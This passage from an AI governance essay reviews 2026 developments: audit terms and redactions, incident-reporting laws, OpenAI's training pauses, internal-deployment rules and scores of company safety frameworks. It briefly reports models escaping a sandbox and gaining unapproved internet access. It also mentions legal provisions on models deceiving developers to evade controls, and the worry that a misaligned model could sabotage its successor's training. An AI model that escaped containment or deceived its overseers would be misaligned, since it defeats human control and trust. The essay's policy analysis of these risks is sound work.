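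Companies can affect when a report appears as well as what is in it. In September, OpenAI proposed principles for assessors that included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is normal for software flaws, which attackers could exploit if they became public too early, but it is harder to justify for findings about how a company makes decisions. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

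The first results under the new terms come from METR, which studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but publicly questioned how Anthropic had applied its own early warning threshold, which METR thought the models had plausibly crossed. Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic did so on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

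Legislators have had the same problem. Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full report, and the company declined. He asked again in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, this time offering to keep the report confidential. Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason to withhold evidence from a committee that agrees to keep it private than to withhold it from the public.

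Both the EU Code and SB 53 leave the choice of auditor to the company. The EU Code requires qualified independent evaluators, but makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that search but find nobody suitable. SB 53 doesn't require an audit. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties and, when it releases a model, report how far third parties were involved, so a developer that used none could comply by reporting that.

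Participants in GovAI's 2023 workshop named the lack of agreed criteria for audits as an obstacle. In November 2026, OpenAI told NPR that there were still no standards for embedded evaluations. Transluce plans to document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. This documentation will help readers judge how independent the audit was, but AEF-1 doesn't define what a model must do to pass.

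### Incidents that harm nobody

Incident reporting has made the most progress from proposal to law. Under the EU Code, companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

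The 2023 statement was broader because it covered near misses and, under it, labs would inform one another as well as the state. Both sets of rules mostly concern harm that has already happened, and neither requires a company to tell its competitors. SB 53 does cover one kind of near miss, in which a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An incident in which a model reaches the internet through a badly configured sandbox, without deceiving or injuring anyone, might not qualify. This gap matters because near misses are much more common than disasters and can reveal the same faults.

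### Pauses that the company starts and ends

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training twice in 2026. In August it paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. Since then, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training has run without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

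The pauses show that a leading company can stop frontier training while competitors continue, which many people had doubted. But they don't quite match what the experts endorsed, because the 2023 statement made dangerous capabilities the trigger, whereas OpenAI paused after containment failures. A better sandbox fixes a containment failure, so OpenAI had an obvious point at which to resume. If a model is dangerous because of the information it can provide about pathogens, there may be no such point, and the pause could last much longer than 11 days.

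OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and when to start again. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined use phrases such as "may consider" about pausing, and don't make clear who makes the final decision. In February, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. The EU Code is firmer, since signatories may continue to develop or release a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, but each company judges this using criteria it wrote itself.

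SB 53 may discourage companies from making firm promises. It can penalise companies for breaking their own frameworks but doesn't require them to pause, so a company that promises to pause at a certain point takes on a legal risk that a competitor with a vaguer framework avoids. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. They did not establish why, and some of the changes may have been sensible corrections.

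### Advance notice to governments

Experts surveyed in 2023 were lukewarm about notifying a state actor before deployment, but European law now requires a form of notice. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the AI Act's computing threshold, which can be long before release. Under the Code, it must also give the AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time the model goes on the market.

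The first of these duties is closer to another 2023 statement, on registering large training runs, which respondents rated similarly low. The second gives the AI Office a description of the risks but little time to act on it. European law also names the body to notify, which the 2023 statement left open. Some of the doubtful respondents might have agreed with a statement that named one.

The United States requires less of companies. California's SB 53 requires a company to publish a report when it releases a model, so the state learns of the release when the public does. OpenAI also works with the American and British governments' AI testing institutes, but it does so voluntarily.

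### Internal deployment

In 2023, experts rated few practices lower than assessing a model before a company's own staff use it, but such assessments have since become one of the main subjects of safety policy. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of any assessments of those risks to the state, by default every three months.

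For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the auditor assess the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. A misaligned model might also interfere with its successor's training long before any customer uses it.

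OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. In September, it went further and argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). It described full safety cases as a goal.

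The incidents of summer 2026 probably sped up these changes, but they didn't cause the Californian law or METR's pilot, which came first. The changes likely also happened because AI agents now do much more of the work inside AI companies. A respondent in 2023 may have pictured engineers trying out a chatbot, and a full risk assessment for that would have seemed excessive.

None of this amounts to treating internal deployment "like" external deployment, the wording used in 2023. SB 53 requires a summary of whatever assessments a company makes, but it doesn't require the same tests for both uses. The EU's rules apply to models that companies put on the market, so it is uncertain whether they cover a model used only inside the company. The public also learns less about internal models. Transluce can examine at least one at OpenAI, but its published results will cover only released models, and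 the unredacted findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### Well-rated practices that companies neglected

The scoring study by Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI suggests that an executive in charge of risk (rated 1.38) and an internal audit team (1.29) have not spread faster than assessments of internal use, even though experts rated them higher. They compared 12 companies' published frameworks with 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from aviation, nuclear power and finance. They gave a score, quotations and reasons for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion.

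Among the 12 companies' frameworks, Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, three companies that mentioned a related role scored 25%, and the other eight apparently described no such role. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

Lack of know-how can't easily explain these gaps. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best existing framework on every criterion:

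| Area | Median | Best existing practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Governance has the largest gap, although companies could copy most of the practices they lack from a competitor. In risk analysis, the best practices combined score only 39%, perhaps because nobody has worked out how to do it well. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, a question on which respondents to the OECD thresholds survey disagreed.

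The study scored documents, so it is better evidence of what companies had promised than of how safely they operated. A score of 18% doesn't mean that a company follows 18% of what experts recommend, because the company may do things it hasn't written down or fail to do things it has promised. Scoring also involves judgement, and Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, helped write the benchmark behind the criteria. The frameworks date from 2025 or earlier, before the embedded audits and the pauses.

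### Adoption without evidence of influence

Several practices that experts endorsed in 2023 have since become law, but this is weak evidence that the surveys had an influence. OpenAI was already planning audits in 2023, so it might have commissioned them even without a survey.

Neither SB 53 nor the safety chapter of the EU Code cites the surveys, and neither does OpenAI's 2025 account of its external testing or Transluce's description of its pilot. SB 53 requires companies to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", so someone could use a survey to argue that a practice qualifies. But most respondents to the later surveys worked outside industry, so a company could reply that their agreement isn't an industry consensus.

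Markus Anderljung, a co-author of the 2023 survey, was a vice-chair of one of the working groups that drafted the EU Code. He may have drawn on the survey's results in that role, or may have held the same views before the survey began. Uuk and colleagues addressed their 2024 findings to the Code's drafters, but the overlap between the final text and their recommendations doesn't show that the drafters used those recommendations.

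Other causes of adoption are better documented. Anthropic promised access for evaluators after the Hugging Face attack had drawn public attention to the risks, and OpenAI followed with its own promise. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI paused training in response to its own models' behaviour.

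The 2023 survey's clearest influence has been on research. Stelling and colleagues write that many of their criteria include practices that the survey found to have broad expert support. If companies change their frameworks to score better on these criteria, the survey will have influenced them indirectly, but Stelling and colleagues' study can't show whether any company has done so.

### Near-unanimity without a stable scientific consensus

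*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., February 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of risk management, from deciding what to assess to reducing the risk. The 29 researchers, led from Oxford, reported a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" in the field. This seems to conflict with a survey in which 98% of experts agreed that labs should assess risks before deployment.

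The two findings concern different questions. The survey asked whether labs should assess risks, while the Oxford researchers asked which processes and techniques would make an assessment work. Jessica Newman and Robert Trager answered the 2023 survey and co-wrote the Oxford paper, so they apparently see no contradiction, although the paper's authors don't necessarily endorse every part of it.

Ziosi and colleagues sort the problems into three types: those on which scientists or engineers lack consensus, those where new AI safety practices conflict with established risk management, and those where there seems to be agreement but companies or others have fallen short in carrying it out. The missing risk officers look like a problem of the third type, since experts supported the role and other industries have long had it. The lack of standards for judging an audit is a problem of the first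 type. Another survey showing 98% support for audits would help with neither, because companies have to act to fill the risk officer role, and setting audit standards requires research on what a good audit is.

The Oxford paper lists open problems and does not measure how much experts disagree. It warns that a topic with many listed problems may simply be one that researchers understand well enough to see what is missing. By that reasoning, the 2026 disputes over redactions and access to staff are partly a sign of progress, since in 2023 there were too few audits for anyone to argue about their terms.
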